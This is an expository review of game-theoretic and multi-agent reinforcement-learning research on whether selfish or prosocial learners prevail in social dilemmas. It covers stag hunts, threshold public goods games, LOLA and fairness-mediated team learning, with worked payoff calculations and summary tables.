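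Selfish types can also take over without lowering anyone's payoff. In a stag hunt, a selfish agent does best to cooperate if its partner is very likely to cooperate, so it behaves like its prosocial neighbours. Tu and Juang (2018) studied games whose players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*. They found that when preferences are unobservable, stable selfish preferences can support any strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would lose by changing its action alone. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria. The general argument therefore implies a loss of welfare only in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game, where selfish play has a single equilibrium with low payoffs.

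A simulation by Galeazzi and Franke roughly indicates how large the selfish advantage is across a wide range of games. Several types of agent played thousands of randomly generated two-player games, with payoffs from 0 to 10, and could not see their partners' types. When all agents expected their partners to choose either action with equal probability, an agent that maximised its own payoff averaged about 6.63 against another such agent, while an altruist averaged about 6.29 against that opponent. The gap was about as large against the other types.

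But payoff maximisers were not always the most successful type. When agents had no definite expectation about their partner and chose the action with the best worst case, only a type that minimised regret was stable. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned against the same action by its partner. This type also considers only its own payoffs, so its success is not evidence that prosocial learners would do better.

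### An all-selfish population and a few altruists

If agents can remember good partners, they no longer meet only at random. In *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, Chavalarias modelled agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in which one moves first and the other responds. Each agent moves first once per period and responds whenever another agent chooses it. Agents keep an address book of partners who cooperated with them. They look for a partner in it with probability 1 − e and otherwise meet someone at random.

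The model has three types of agent. Altruists always cooperate. Reciprocators copy the first mover when they respond. Selfish agents always defect when they respond, and when they move first they look for altruists in their address books to exploit.

Chavalarias proved that if only selfish agents and altruists exist, an all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable. The proof assumes an infinite population and a payoff P for mutual defection that is larger than the zero an exploited cooperator gets. For a small altruist share γ, the altruists' return minus the selfish agents' return is approximately

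−2P + [(1 − e)θ/(1 − θ)]γ,

where θ is an agent's chance of surviving each period. The first term is the cost of being an altruist among selfish agents. A selfish agent earns P as first mover and, on average, another P as responder. A lone altruist earns nothing in either role. The second term is positive, but it vanishes as altruists become rare, so a few altruists cannot get started.

A selfish population can resist a few altruists without being able to win from every starting share, as this model shows. Chavalarias examined a case in which mutual defection yields a payoff of 0.3, mutual cooperation yields 0.7, agents live for about 100 periods and 30% of partner choices are random. The model's approximate payoff formulas imply that altruists in this case earn more than selfish agents once they exceed about 6% of the population. Above that share, altruists gain more from being repeatedly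 chosen as partners by other altruists than they lose to selfish agents.

If all meetings are random (e = 1), the same formulas give a gap of −2P at every mixture. Selfish agents then take over from any starting share, as they do in the linear public goods game. Adding reciprocators can also let altruists invade a selfish population.

### If agents can recognise types

When agents can see each other's types, an agent's preferences can work as a commitment. Others see that it is bound to act in a certain way and adjust their behavior, and the agent may gain more from this than it loses by being committed.

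Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, worked out when evolution favours prosocial agents. In their model, agents meet at random in groups of n, know one another's preferences and choose how much effort to put into a public good. The evolving trait is the weight λ that an agent gives to each other group member's payoff. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent with a negative λ prefers others to earn less.

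The result depends on a number σ, which measures how far the agents' efforts complement one another. With the cost and benefit curves from the paper's simulations, evolution leads towards

λ* = (σ − 0.5)/(0.5n + σ − 0.5).

Exact selfishness is the end point only when σ is 0.5. Above 0.5, extra effort by one agent leads others to work harder, so agents known to be prosocial gain. In pairs with σ = 0.7, the weight settles at about 0.17. Below 0.5, others work harder if an agent does less, so agents known to be antisocial gain. With σ = 0.3, the weight settles at −0.25. When efforts are even easier to substitute, the population splits into several coexisting types.

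In large groups, one agent has little influence on the rest, so the commitment loses most of its value. With σ = 0.7, the formula gives a weight of only about 0.006 in groups of 64. In the linear public goods game, a visible commitment to contribute doesn't help an agent whose companions are all selfish, because they do best by keeping their units whatever the agent does.

Visible preferences may put selfish players at a disadvantage without helping prosocial ones. *Interdependent Preference Formation* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) studies players who care about both their own payoffs and earning more than others. In shared-resource and public goods games, these players earn strictly more than purely selfish ones in every equilibrium.

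Prosocial types can also use visibility to cooperate only with their own kind. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace this idea to a 1990 paper by Robson and call it the secret handshake. Suppose that selfish pairs earn 2 each, and that prosocial newcomers defect against selfish agents but cooperate with one another and earn 4 each. If x is the newcomers' share, a newcomer earns 2 + 2x on average, while a selfish agent earns 2. The newcomers therefore have an advantage at any share above zero, though it is tiny at first. This may work even when agents seldom recognise one another's types. Tu and Juang constructed a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable whenever there is any chance of observing preferences.

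However, selfish agents may learn to imitate the handshake, so Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, agents can give up some fitness to become more cognitively sophisticated, which creates some chance of misleading less sophisticated partners about their preferences and intentions. When neither partner is deceived, they see each other's preferences.

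Cooperation is stable if an agent's gain from defecting on a cooperator is smaller than the effective cost of deception, and unstable if the gain is larger. The effective cost is the smallest ratio, across levels of sophistication, of the cost of the extra sophistication to the probability that it fools the least sophisticated opponent. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3 and defecting on a cooperator gives a payoff of 4, so the gain is 1. If the level with the smallest ratio costs 0.6 and works half the time, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. If it works 80% of the time, the effective cost is 0.75 and cooperation is unstable.

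This result requires equally sophisticated partners to observe each other's preferences perfectly, a demanding assumption for artificial agents that meet anonymously. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* identifies a further difficulty with commitment arguments. Earlier models often assume that agents always choose the best action given their preferences and beliefs. If some agents can instead commit to a fixed action regardless of their beliefs, caring about others is no longer the only stable strategy.

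### If like meets like

Prosocial types can survive even when nobody can recognise them, if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. This could happen if agents copy their neighbours' types and also play with those neighbours.

In the linear public goods game, suppose that each companion is certain to be of an agent's own type with probability m and is otherwise a random draw from the population. A contributor then has, on average, m(n − 1) more contributing companions than a free-rider has. Each of them is worth k/n to it, so contributors earn more if

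m > (n − k)/[k(n − 1)].

This is also the bound that the weight w must exceed for a prosocial learner to contribute. With k = 2, m has to exceed 1/3 in groups of four and about 0.49 in groups of 64. Above this bound, contributors take over from any starting share. There is still no invasion threshold, because the gap between the types is the same at every mixture.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, proved a more general result for private preferences. When individuals tend to meet others of their own type, the stable type is partly selfish and partly moral, where being moral means doing what would be right if everyone did the same. This type is more moral when such meetings are more frequent. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* adds that preferences can influence who meets whom, so a full account has to explain the matching too.

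### If partners adapt to each other

The general argument that selfish learners take over requires selfish and prosocial agents to face the same behaviour from others. Learning agents can break this condition without seeing anyone's type, because two agents who play together for thousands of rounds adapt to each other. A selfish learner may therefore end up behaving differently with a prosocial partner than with a selfish one.

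Prosocial learners have a chance to spread when selfish pairs get stuck in a poor outcome. Two selfish learners may settle on mutual defection even if lasting cooperation would also be an equilibrium of the repeated game. With the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, they then earn 1 each per round. If a prosocial newcomer cooperates with frequency q and its selfish partner learns to cooperate with frequency p, the newcomer earns 1 + 3p − q per round, which is more than 1 if p is greater than q/3.

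A newcomer that always cooperates can therefore invade if its selfish partners learn to cooperate more than a third of the time. But learners that value only the total payoff may not give selfish partners an incentive to cooperate, since they may keep cooperating with partners that defect, as Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agents did.

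## The view that a critical mass decides

In the linear public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do, so free-riding has the same advantage however many people cooperate. In many other joint efforts, the effect of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. If a hunt needs three hunters, for example, two will catch nothing. When cooperating benefits the cooperator only if enough others join in, there can be a critical mass, a share of cooperators above which cooperating is the better choice and below which cooperation dies out.

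### Two hunters

The simplest example is the stag hunt. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses a version in which a hare hunter always earns 1. A stag hunter earns s, which is greater than 1, if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. When a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns sx on average, so hunting stag is the better choice if x is above 1/s. The rest-point formula for pairs gives the same threshold. With s = 1.8, the tipping point is about 56%.

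Populations with too few cooperators to pass the tipping point can stay that way for a long time. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* reports on 30 simulated populations of robots that had first evolved to hunt hares alone. After the researchers added stags, cooperative hunting evolved in only one population, and even there stags made up less than 30% of the catch.

### The chance of being the deciding contributor

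In larger groups, the number of hunters needed may be smaller than the group. Suppose that groups of n agents form at random, that contributing costs 1, and that every member receives a benefit k if at least m members contribute. (Here k is the benefit itself, not a multiplier on contributions.)

An agent's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly m − 1 of its n − 1 companions contribute. With fewer, the effort fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. If a share x of the population contributes, an agent's chance of being the deciding contributor is

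Γ(x) = (n − 1 choose m − 1) x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−m),

where the first factor counts the ways of picking m − 1 contributors from n − 1 companions. The contributor pays 1 in every case and gains k only when it is decisive. If prosocial agents always contribute and selfish agents never do, then

π_P − π_S = kΓ(x) − 1.

An agent gains by contributing when k times its chance of being decisive exceeds 1. When m is more than 1 but less than n, this chance is zero if nobody else contributes or if everybody else does, and it peaks at x = (m − 1)/(n − 1).

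With four agents and two contributors needed, Γ(x) = 3x(1 − x)², which peaks at 4/9 when x = 1/3. An agent can therefore gain by contributing only if k is above 2.25. At k = 2, selfish agents take over from any starting share, even though everyone earns 1 if all contribute and nothing if nobody does.

At k = 3, the gap is 9x(1 − x)² − 1, which is zero near x = 0.16 and x = 0.55. The lower point is unstable, so contributors die out if their share starts below it. If their share starts above it, it moves towards 0.55, where the mixture is stable. The five-agent river game follows the same formula, with n = 5, m = 3 and k = 4.

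A critical mass of this kind does not keep selfish agents out. They invade an all-prosocial population and stop at a share of 45%, and they take over only if they start above 84%. How far they get depends on how many contributors the group needs. For groups of four with k = 3, the formula gives:

| Contributors needed | Selfish agents invade and settle at a share of | Selfish agents take over if they start above |
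|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | never |
| 2 | 45% | 84% |
| 3 | 16% | 55% |
| 4 | they cannot invade | 31% |

Requiring more contributors leaves more of them in the stable mixture but makes that mixture harder to reach. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* argues that a higher requirement can favour cooperation. The table shows strict bistability only when all four must contribute.

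With two contributors needed and k = 3, an all-prosocial group earns 2 per agent. A population with about 18% selfish agents earns about 2.12 per agent, because some contributions in the all-prosocial group were unnecessary. The average return is about 1.73 at the stable mixture and falls to 1 when about 64% of agents are selfish. Between 64% and 84%, the population has lost more than half the benefit of full cooperation, but prosocial agents still earn more than selfish ones, so the prosocial share recovers.

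### Risk, noise and small populations

In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) reached the same condition from a model of shared danger, with climate agreements in mind. Each member of a group starts with an endowment, and contributors give up a fraction c of theirs. If too few contribute, there is a probability r that everyone loses what they have left. A member whose contribution decides the outcome gives up c to remove a risk r, so contributing is worthwhile if Γ(x) is larger than c/r, which takes the place of 1/k.

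In the main example, groups have six members, three must contribute, and c is 0.1. The chance of being decisive is never higher than about 0.35, so contributing is never worthwhile if the risk is below about 29%. At a risk of 50%, the critical mass is 20% of the population by the formula, and the stable mixture has 63% contributors. Greater risk makes cooperation easier to start and more widespread. If failure makes the loss certain, the critical mass drops to 12% and the stable share of contributors rises to 74%.

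The tipping point is a firm boundary only in very large populations. Santos and Pacheco also simulated a population of 50 in which individuals sometimes made mistakes in copying others or switched at random. When risk was high, chance carried the population past the tipping point, and it spent most of its time with contributors in the majority, wherever it had started. Small groups did better than large ones, which led Santos and Pacheco to favour many local agreements over a single global one.

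Small populations can also hurt cooperation. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues studied groups of ten that needed five contributors in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (2009). When the whole population had only ten members, everyone was in the same group and received the same benefit, so contributors always earned less than the rest. With 20 members, contributors had an advantage only when the population was split almost evenly between contributors and non-contributors. The tipping point appeared as the population grew. Pacheco and colleagues also cite an older result about the two-player stag hunt, that if players rarely switch strategies at random, the population spends almost all its time without cooperation.

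Their model is the linear public goods game with a minimum number of contributors, below which the group produces nothing. Their simplest example is a boat with three people, at least two of whom must row. Suppose each contributor puts in 1 unit, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 and shared equally among the three. Without a minimum, a contributor gets back only 0.83 of the unit they put in, so contributing always leaves them worse off. With a minimum of two, contributors die out if they start below about 46% of the population, but otherwise settle at about 88%.

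The minimum only takes away what a lone contributor would have produced, so it never raises anyone's payoff. But it makes the second contribution worth far more, because that contribution releases the value of both. By contributing, the second contributor moves from a payoff of 0 to a net payoff of about 0.67, whereas without the minimum it would lose about 0.17.

### What tips is behaviour

All these calculations treat a type as a fixed behaviour, so they do not refute the argument that a selfish agent earns at least as much as a prosocial one when nobody can recognise types and groups form at random. In the game with four agents, two contributors needed and k = 3, contributing earns more than not contributing when 30% of agents contribute, so a selfish learner would contribute too. Once more than 55% contribute, it would stop and earn more than the agents who continue.

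A critical mass therefore protects prosocial types against selfish agents that learn slowly or that always defect, as an assistant with a fixed selfish instruction might. If selfish agents adapt quickly, the threshold determines what everybody does but may be a poor predictor of which type spreads. When everyone hunts stag, selfish and prosocial agents earn the same, so the mix of types can drift.

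Critical mass theory, which Marwell and Oliver set out in 1993, distinguishes a start-up problem, when too few have joined to make joining worthwhile, from a free-rider problem, when enough have joined that others can stay out. The two problems occur at opposite ends of the curve, where kΓ(x) − 1 is negative. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) found both problems among 24 agents that each learned only from their own reward. The agents ate berries, which ripened faster when more of them were the same colour, and could replant berries in another colour. Each agent got a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Everyone gained if the whole field had one colour, but planting took effort that an agent could have spent eating. The agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without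 a prosocial objective, sometimes on a colour that was not their favourite, although the threshold made coordination harder to reach.

### Helping learners over the threshold

If selfish learners can cooperate once they expect enough others to, a few prosocial learners may be useful as starters. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested this early in the development of multi-agent deep learning. Their prosocial agent gives a weight v to its partner's payoff and 1 − v to its own. In their matrix game, joint hunting pays 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays a lower amount g. An agent prefers to hunt if it believes its partner will hunt with a probability above

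p* = (1 − v)(1 − g)/(2 − g).

If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish agent must be at least 75% confident that its partner will hunt. An agent that weights both payoffs equally needs only 37.5%, because it also counts its partner's gain from a joint hunt and gives less weight to its own loss when the partner is unharmed. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising the weight either player puts on the other's payoff enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting.

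They then trained pairs with policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts an agent's behaviour in the direction that raises its expected reward. Selfish pairs did poorly when the payoff for hunting alone was low. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) likewise found that policy gradient rarely reached joint stag hunting, and did so less often as that payoff fell. But Peysakhovich and Lerer's pairs did almost as well with one prosocial learner as with two. The prosocial learner hunted on weaker evidence, its partner learned that hunting was safe, and both got the higher payoff.

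This result does not fit the critical-mass view neatly. Suppose, for illustration, that selfish pairs earn 1.2 each on average, while pairs with at least one prosocial member earn 1.8 each. In the meta-game, a = b = c = 1.8 and d = 1.2. Prosocial agents then out-earn selfish ones by 0.6 times the selfish share, so they spread from any starting point, although their advantage shrinks as selfish agents become rare. The contest between types therefore has no tipping point, even though the game the agents play has one. This calculation leaves out the losses from hunting alone early in training, which would matter if the learning horizon were short.

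Coordination was harder to improve in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a star-shaped network, where four agents each played only with the one in the centre. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly improved the odds of joint hunting. When everyone played with everyone, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a third game, each of five agents chose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort in the group set the benefit for all. Coordination in this game was poor even when all five were prosocial.

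The details of the game also mattered for pairs. Making one agent in the pair prosocial helped in a game where plants were worth more if both players let them ripen, since an agent could easily stumble on a ripe plant and learn to wait. It helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest player, because that player tended to meet the stag alone during early random exploration, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that a prosocial agent does worse than a selfish one if its partner does not adapt, and that partners can exploit it in a social dilemma where a player gains by defecting on a cooperator.

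Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, kept all agents selfish but let them give away reward. Each agent chose whether to hunt or forage and whether to give its partner a gift of 10. In a one-shot game, giving always lowers the giver's own reward, so the gifts disappear by the time learning settles, and the possible end points are the same as without gifts. During training, though, a gift can offset the loss from a failed hunt. A lone hunter who would have lost 6 ends up with 4 if its partner gives.

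They trained the agents with deep Q-networks, which do Q-learning with a neural network, and ran every version 1,024 times.

| Game | Payoff for hunting alone | Runs ending in joint hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| two players, low risk | −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| two players, medium risk | −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| two players, high risk | −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| three players | −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
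| four players | −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous. When the risk was low, they did slight harm, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, most runs ended in foraging, and the gains were smaller in groups of three and four. The payoffs for hunting and foraging stayed the same, so a tipping point calculated from them alone would not reflect the effect of gifts.

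### Learners that anticipate learning

In the journal article *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bouteiller and colleagues looked for a critical mass of a different kind of agent in a much larger population. Their 200,000 agents played the stag hunt described above. Some used ordinary policy gradient. Each of these agents works out how its payoff would change if it hunted stag a little more often, assuming its partner's behaviour stays the same. Bouteiller and colleagues call such agents naive because the partner is learning too.

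The others used LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and v₁ and v₂ their expected payoffs. A naive agent changes θ₁ to increase v₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes it to increase

v₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η∇v₂,

where ∇v₂ is the direction in which a change in θ₂ would raise the partner's payoff fastest, and η is the partner's learning rate. Δθ₂ is thus the step that a naive partner would take next. Because this step depends on what the first agent does, a LOLA agent takes into account how its own behaviour will alter what its partner learns.

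In the stag hunt, for example, suppose both agents hunt stag half the time and s = 1.8. Hunting stag slightly more often changes an agent's immediate payoff at a rate of 1.8 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.1, so a naive learner shifts towards hare. But it also gives the partner more reason to hunt stag, which benefits the agent. LOLA's extra terms account for this benefit, and they add 0.18 at the learning rate of 1 that Bouteiller and colleagues used. The total is +0.08, so a LOLA agent shifts towards stag.

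LOLA agents look one step ahead, and they use the partner's payoff only to predict what the partner will learn. They are therefore selfish learners by the definition used here.

In the simulations, every agent started with a probability of hunting stag near one half. At each step, the program paired all agents at random, and each agent made one learning update. A population of naive learners soon hunted only hare, while a population of LOLA learners came to hunt only stag. In mixed populations with s = 1.8, everyone came to hunt stag, including the naive learners, if LOLA learners made up more than 86% of the population.

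The figure fell as the payoff for joint hunting rose, and reached zero at s = 2, as the game's own tipping point would suggest. At s = 1.8, stag hunting is the better choice once it makes up 56% of choices, but the population starts at about 50%, so LOLA learners have to make up the difference. At s = 2, the tipping point is 50%, which is about where the population starts.

The 86% is therefore not a share of stag hunters or of prosocial agents. It isn't an invasion threshold either, because each agent kept the same learning rule throughout, so no rule could spread by earning more. If rules could spread, LOLA might become less common just when it was needed. As long as fewer than 56% of choices are stag, an agent that hunts stag more often than others earns less than they do. LOLA learners are in this position early on. Partners also change at every step, so when a LOLA learner teaches another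 agent to hunt stag, the benefit goes mostly to whoever meets that agent next.

### Why one threshold says little about another

The main objection to the critical-mass view is that the threshold depends on the game and the learning rule. In the stag hunt with s = 1.8, when naive learners start by hunting stag 50% of the time, the threshold is 86% if the other agents are LOLA learners but only a little over 11% if they always hunt stag. These committed hunters raise the average past the tipping point of 56%, and from there the naive learners' own rewards lead them to stag.

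*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) analyses such committed agents in general. If committed cooperators alone exceed the tipping point, the rest of a stag-hunt population ends up cooperating from any starting state. If there are so many committed defectors that the other agents can't reach the tipping point, eventually only the committed cooperators cooperate. With s = 1.8, this requires just over 44% of the population to be committed hare hunters. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the starting state and on chance, and each additional committed cooperator shortens the expected time until the population crosses the tipping point by chance. In games where cooperating becomes less rewarding as more agents do it, committed cooperators may not raise overall cooperation, because the others cooperate less to compensate.

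LOLA's influence also varied between games. Bouteiller and colleagues found that LOLA learners in rock-paper-scissors brought everyone to the game's equilibrium even when 70% of the population was naive. In a game of conflict over food, populations of LOLA learners took longer to settle than naive ones but reached the same average behaviour.

How agents revise their behaviour affects the threshold even when none of them anticipates what others will do. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes public goods games on a grid in which players either copied more successful neighbours or used Q-learning. Cooperation took hold among Q-learners at a substantially smaller multiplier on contributions, and at a smaller one still if players could sit out. A threshold measured among imitators may therefore be too high for agents that learn from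 their own rewards.

Defenders of the view can reply that they need only the shape of the curve, not a universal number. Some evidence supports this. Raising the reward for success made cooperation easier to reach in both Santos and Pacheco's model and the LOLA simulations, and increasing a lone hunter's loss from failure made it harder in the experiments with pairs. But predicting whether a given population will tip still requires knowing how its agents will behave at the start, and training can change that. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a language model during training on collective rewards and tested it in games outside the training. In a stag hunt, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds out of three fell from 2.97 to 1.47. Later versions reasoned at greater length and dwelt more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff. Training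 on collective rewards did not keep these agents confident enough in one another to keep hunting stag.

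## The view that some prosocial learners win even when rare

A rare prosocial agent almost never meets another of its kind, so it can spread only if it earns more with selfish partners than selfish agents earn with one another (b > d in the two-type meta-game). McAvoy and colleagues designed a learner that meets this condition in most of the games they tried.

### Strategies that a learner can adjust

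Their main example is the repeated donation game. In each round, a player can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators each gain 1, two defectors gain nothing, and a lone cooperator loses 1 while its partner gains 2. Each pair plays 1,000 rounds on average.

Both players use memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Each strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1. An unconditional defector's probabilities are all 0.

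Players improve their strategies by local random search. At each learning step, one of the two players generates a candidate strategy by randomly shifting each probability in its current strategy by at most 0.1. The player switches if the candidate does better by the player's own objective, assuming the partner's strategy stays the same.

Selfish learners can easily get stuck this way. If both always defect, either one would do worse by switching to a slightly more cooperative strategy, because the other would still defect, so neither switches. Two selfish learners that started from mutual defection never left it. The about 6% of selfish pairs that reached mutual cooperation had started from random strategies.

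### Fairness-mediated team learning

McAvoy and colleagues call their prosocial learner's rule fairness-mediated team learning, or FMTL. At each step, the learner tries either to raise the pair's total payoff or to narrow the payoff gap. It chooses the total with probability

ω = exp[−(π_X − π_Y)²/(2σ²)],

where π_X and π_Y are the players' current payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, the learner always works on the total if payoffs are equal. At a gap of 0.1, it does so 61% of the time, and at a gap of 0.3, only about 1% of the time.

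Both objectives have a simple meaning in this game. If one player cooperates in a fraction f of rounds and the other in a fraction g, then over a long game

total payoff = (b − c)(f + g), and

payoff gap = (b + c)|f − g|.

The learner therefore raises the total by getting the pair to cooperate more, and narrows the gap by matching its partner's rate of cooperation. With b = 2 and c = 1, a difference of 10 percentage points between the two rates produces a gap of 0.3, which is enough to make the learner focus almost entirely on fairness.

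### From mutual defection to cooperation

Suppose an FMTL learner and a selfish learner both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL learner looks for a way to raise their combined payoff. It might try a strategy that cooperates 10% of the time after mutual defection and never right after a round in which it cooperated alone. It would then cooperate in about 9% of rounds, lowering its own payoff from 0 to −0.09 and raising its partner's from 0 to 0.18. A selfish learner would reject this strategy, but the FMTL learner accepts it because the combined payoff rises.

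The gap is now 0.27, so there is about a 98% chance that the learner's next decision concerns fairness. The learner accepts candidates that give less to a partner that keeps defecting.

Meanwhile, the learner's response to cooperation can change freely, because the two probabilities that apply after the partner cooperates hardly affect anyone's payoff as long as the partner never does. When the learner adopts a candidate for other reasons, it also adopts whatever values the candidate has for these two probabilities. Both started at zero, so at first they can only rise.

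At some point, this response becomes strong enough to give the selfish partner a reason to cooperate. Consider the simple case in which the FMTL learner reacts only to its partner's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. If the partner cooperates once more, it pays c, and the learner becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round by p − q, which is worth b(p − q) to the partner. Cooperation therefore pays if

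p − q > c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the FMTL learner has to cooperate over 50 percentage points more often after cooperation than after defection. Once it does, the selfish learner raises its own payoff by moving even slightly towards cooperation, so it makes that move. The gap narrows, the FMTL learner goes back to raising the total, and cooperation grows further, all without any change in the selfish learner's objective.

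In 100,000 runs from random starting strategies, over 99% of these mixed pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Their final strategies varied widely, but in most runs both players always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation.

McAvoy and colleagues also tested simpler learners against a selfish partner. A learner that maximized only the total payoff came to cooperate whatever its partner did, and the partner exploited it in most runs. If p and q are both close to 1, a defector loses almost nothing by defecting. The utilitarian agents of Tennant and colleagues had the same problem. A learner that maximized only fairness got the same payoff as its partner, but often a low one, since mutual defection is already fair. When the researchers combined fairness with the learner's own payoff, the pair did about as badly as two selfish learners, because such a learner has no incentive to accept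 the first loss.

### How long selection waits

The first loss matters for selection. McAvoy and colleagues recorded every pairing's average payoffs after each number of learning steps and used them in the replicator equation. In the table, a, b, c and d are the payoffs of the two-type meta-game, with FMTL as the prosocial type.

| Learning steps before selection compares the types | Payoffs | Outcome |
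|---|---|---|
| fewer than about 20 | c > a and d > b | selfish learning wins from any starting share |
| about 20 to 60 | a > c and d > b | each type keeps the other out once common enough |
| more than about 60 | a > c and b > d | FMTL wins from any starting share |

Each of the three views therefore holds at some stage for the same two learners in the same game. At first, a selfish learner profits from its partner's generosity. After about 20 steps, FMTL learners earn more with one another than a selfish learner earns with an FMTL partner. It takes about 60 steps for an FMTL learner to earn more with a selfish partner than selfish learners earn with one another, which lets it spread when rare.

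Sixty steps may be a long time in practice. The simulated learners calculate exactly what a candidate would earn over a game of about 1,000 rounds, but agents that had to learn this by playing would need many rounds for each step.

With payoffs from the end of learning, FMTL took over from a starting share of one in a thousand for every benefit tested between b = 2 and b = 15. A rough calculation for b = 2 shows how. Suppose that every pair with an FMTL member earns 1 each, while selfish pairs average 0.06, because about 6% of them cooperate and the rest earn nothing. Then

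dx/dt = 0.94x(1 − x)²,

where x is the share of FMTL learners. They need about 8 units of time to grow from 0.1% to half the population, but another 109 to reach 99%. The last selfish learners disappear slowly because nearly all their partners have taught them to cooperate, and they earn almost as much as anyone else. They lose out only when they meet one another.

The average return per agent in this calculation is 1 − 0.94(1 − x)². A selfish share of 30% lowers it by only about 8%, and it takes a selfish share of 71% to remove half the benefit of cooperation. In the linear public goods game with fixed roles, a selfish share of 50% removes half the benefit.

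FMTL may need less time if learners interact and compete mainly with their neighbours. McAvoy and colleagues applied a standard approximation for networks in which payoffs have a weak effect on which types spread. Their formula implies that a rare FMTL type can spread when each agent has four neighbours and a equals c, even if b is below d by up to about 36% of the difference between a and d.

### Where selfish learning survives

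The researchers repeated the comparison in other two-player games, with payoffs R for mutual cooperation, S for a lone cooperator, T for a lone defector and P for mutual defection. The percentages show how often each pairing reached roughly the highest possible total payoff.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Two selfish learners | FMTL with a selfish learner | With a long learning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
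| donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | over 99% | FMTL takes over |
| prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% | FMTL takes over |
| prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | over 99% | FMTL takes over |
| stag hunt, first version | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% | FMTL takes over |
| stag hunt, second version | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% | FMTL takes over |
| snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% | FMTL takes over |
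| snowdrift, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | over 99% | over 99% | almost no difference |
| hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | over 99% | over 99% | almost no difference |

Selfish learning can survive in the last two games because pairs of selfish learners earn almost the highest joint payoff there. In the hero game, a pair earns most when one player cooperates and the other defects, which gives the cooperator 3 and the defector 2. Two selfish learners often settle into these roles permanently. FMTL learners take turns instead, so both average 2.5. This is fairer, but the average payoff for the type is the same, and the replicator equation depends only on averages.

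With shorter horizons, selfish learners do better in these two games because FMTL learners take longer to settle. In the snowdrift game where taking turns is best, FMTL learners also end up cooperating mutually slightly more often, which is fair but gives each player 3 instead of an average of 4.5. When selfish learners survive, they do little harm to collective return in either game.

FMTL has a different weakness in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 3. Two defectors earn 6 together, but a cooperator and a defector earn only 5. A learner that starts cooperating alone therefore lowers the total, and even two FMTL learners cannot leave mutual defection once they reach it. FMTL still takes over because, from random starting strategies, it ends up in mutual defection less often than selfish learning does.

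A short argument explains most of the table. Let M be the highest average payoff that a pair can reach. If two prosocial agents reach it, then a = M. If the prosocial agent also earns at least as much as its selfish partner in a mixed pair, then c cannot exceed M, so selfish newcomers cannot out-earn the residents. If the mixed pair also reaches M and splits it equally, then b = M, and prosocial agents can invade when rare whenever selfish pairs average less than M.

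### Choosing partners instead of teaching them

Agents may also be able to leave selfish partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* models agents who pair up by mutual consent and agree on how to play, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who takes which role. An agreement lasts only if neither partner would gain by breaking it, and a pairing lasts only if no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. The paper compares the types' material payoffs once all pairings are stable.

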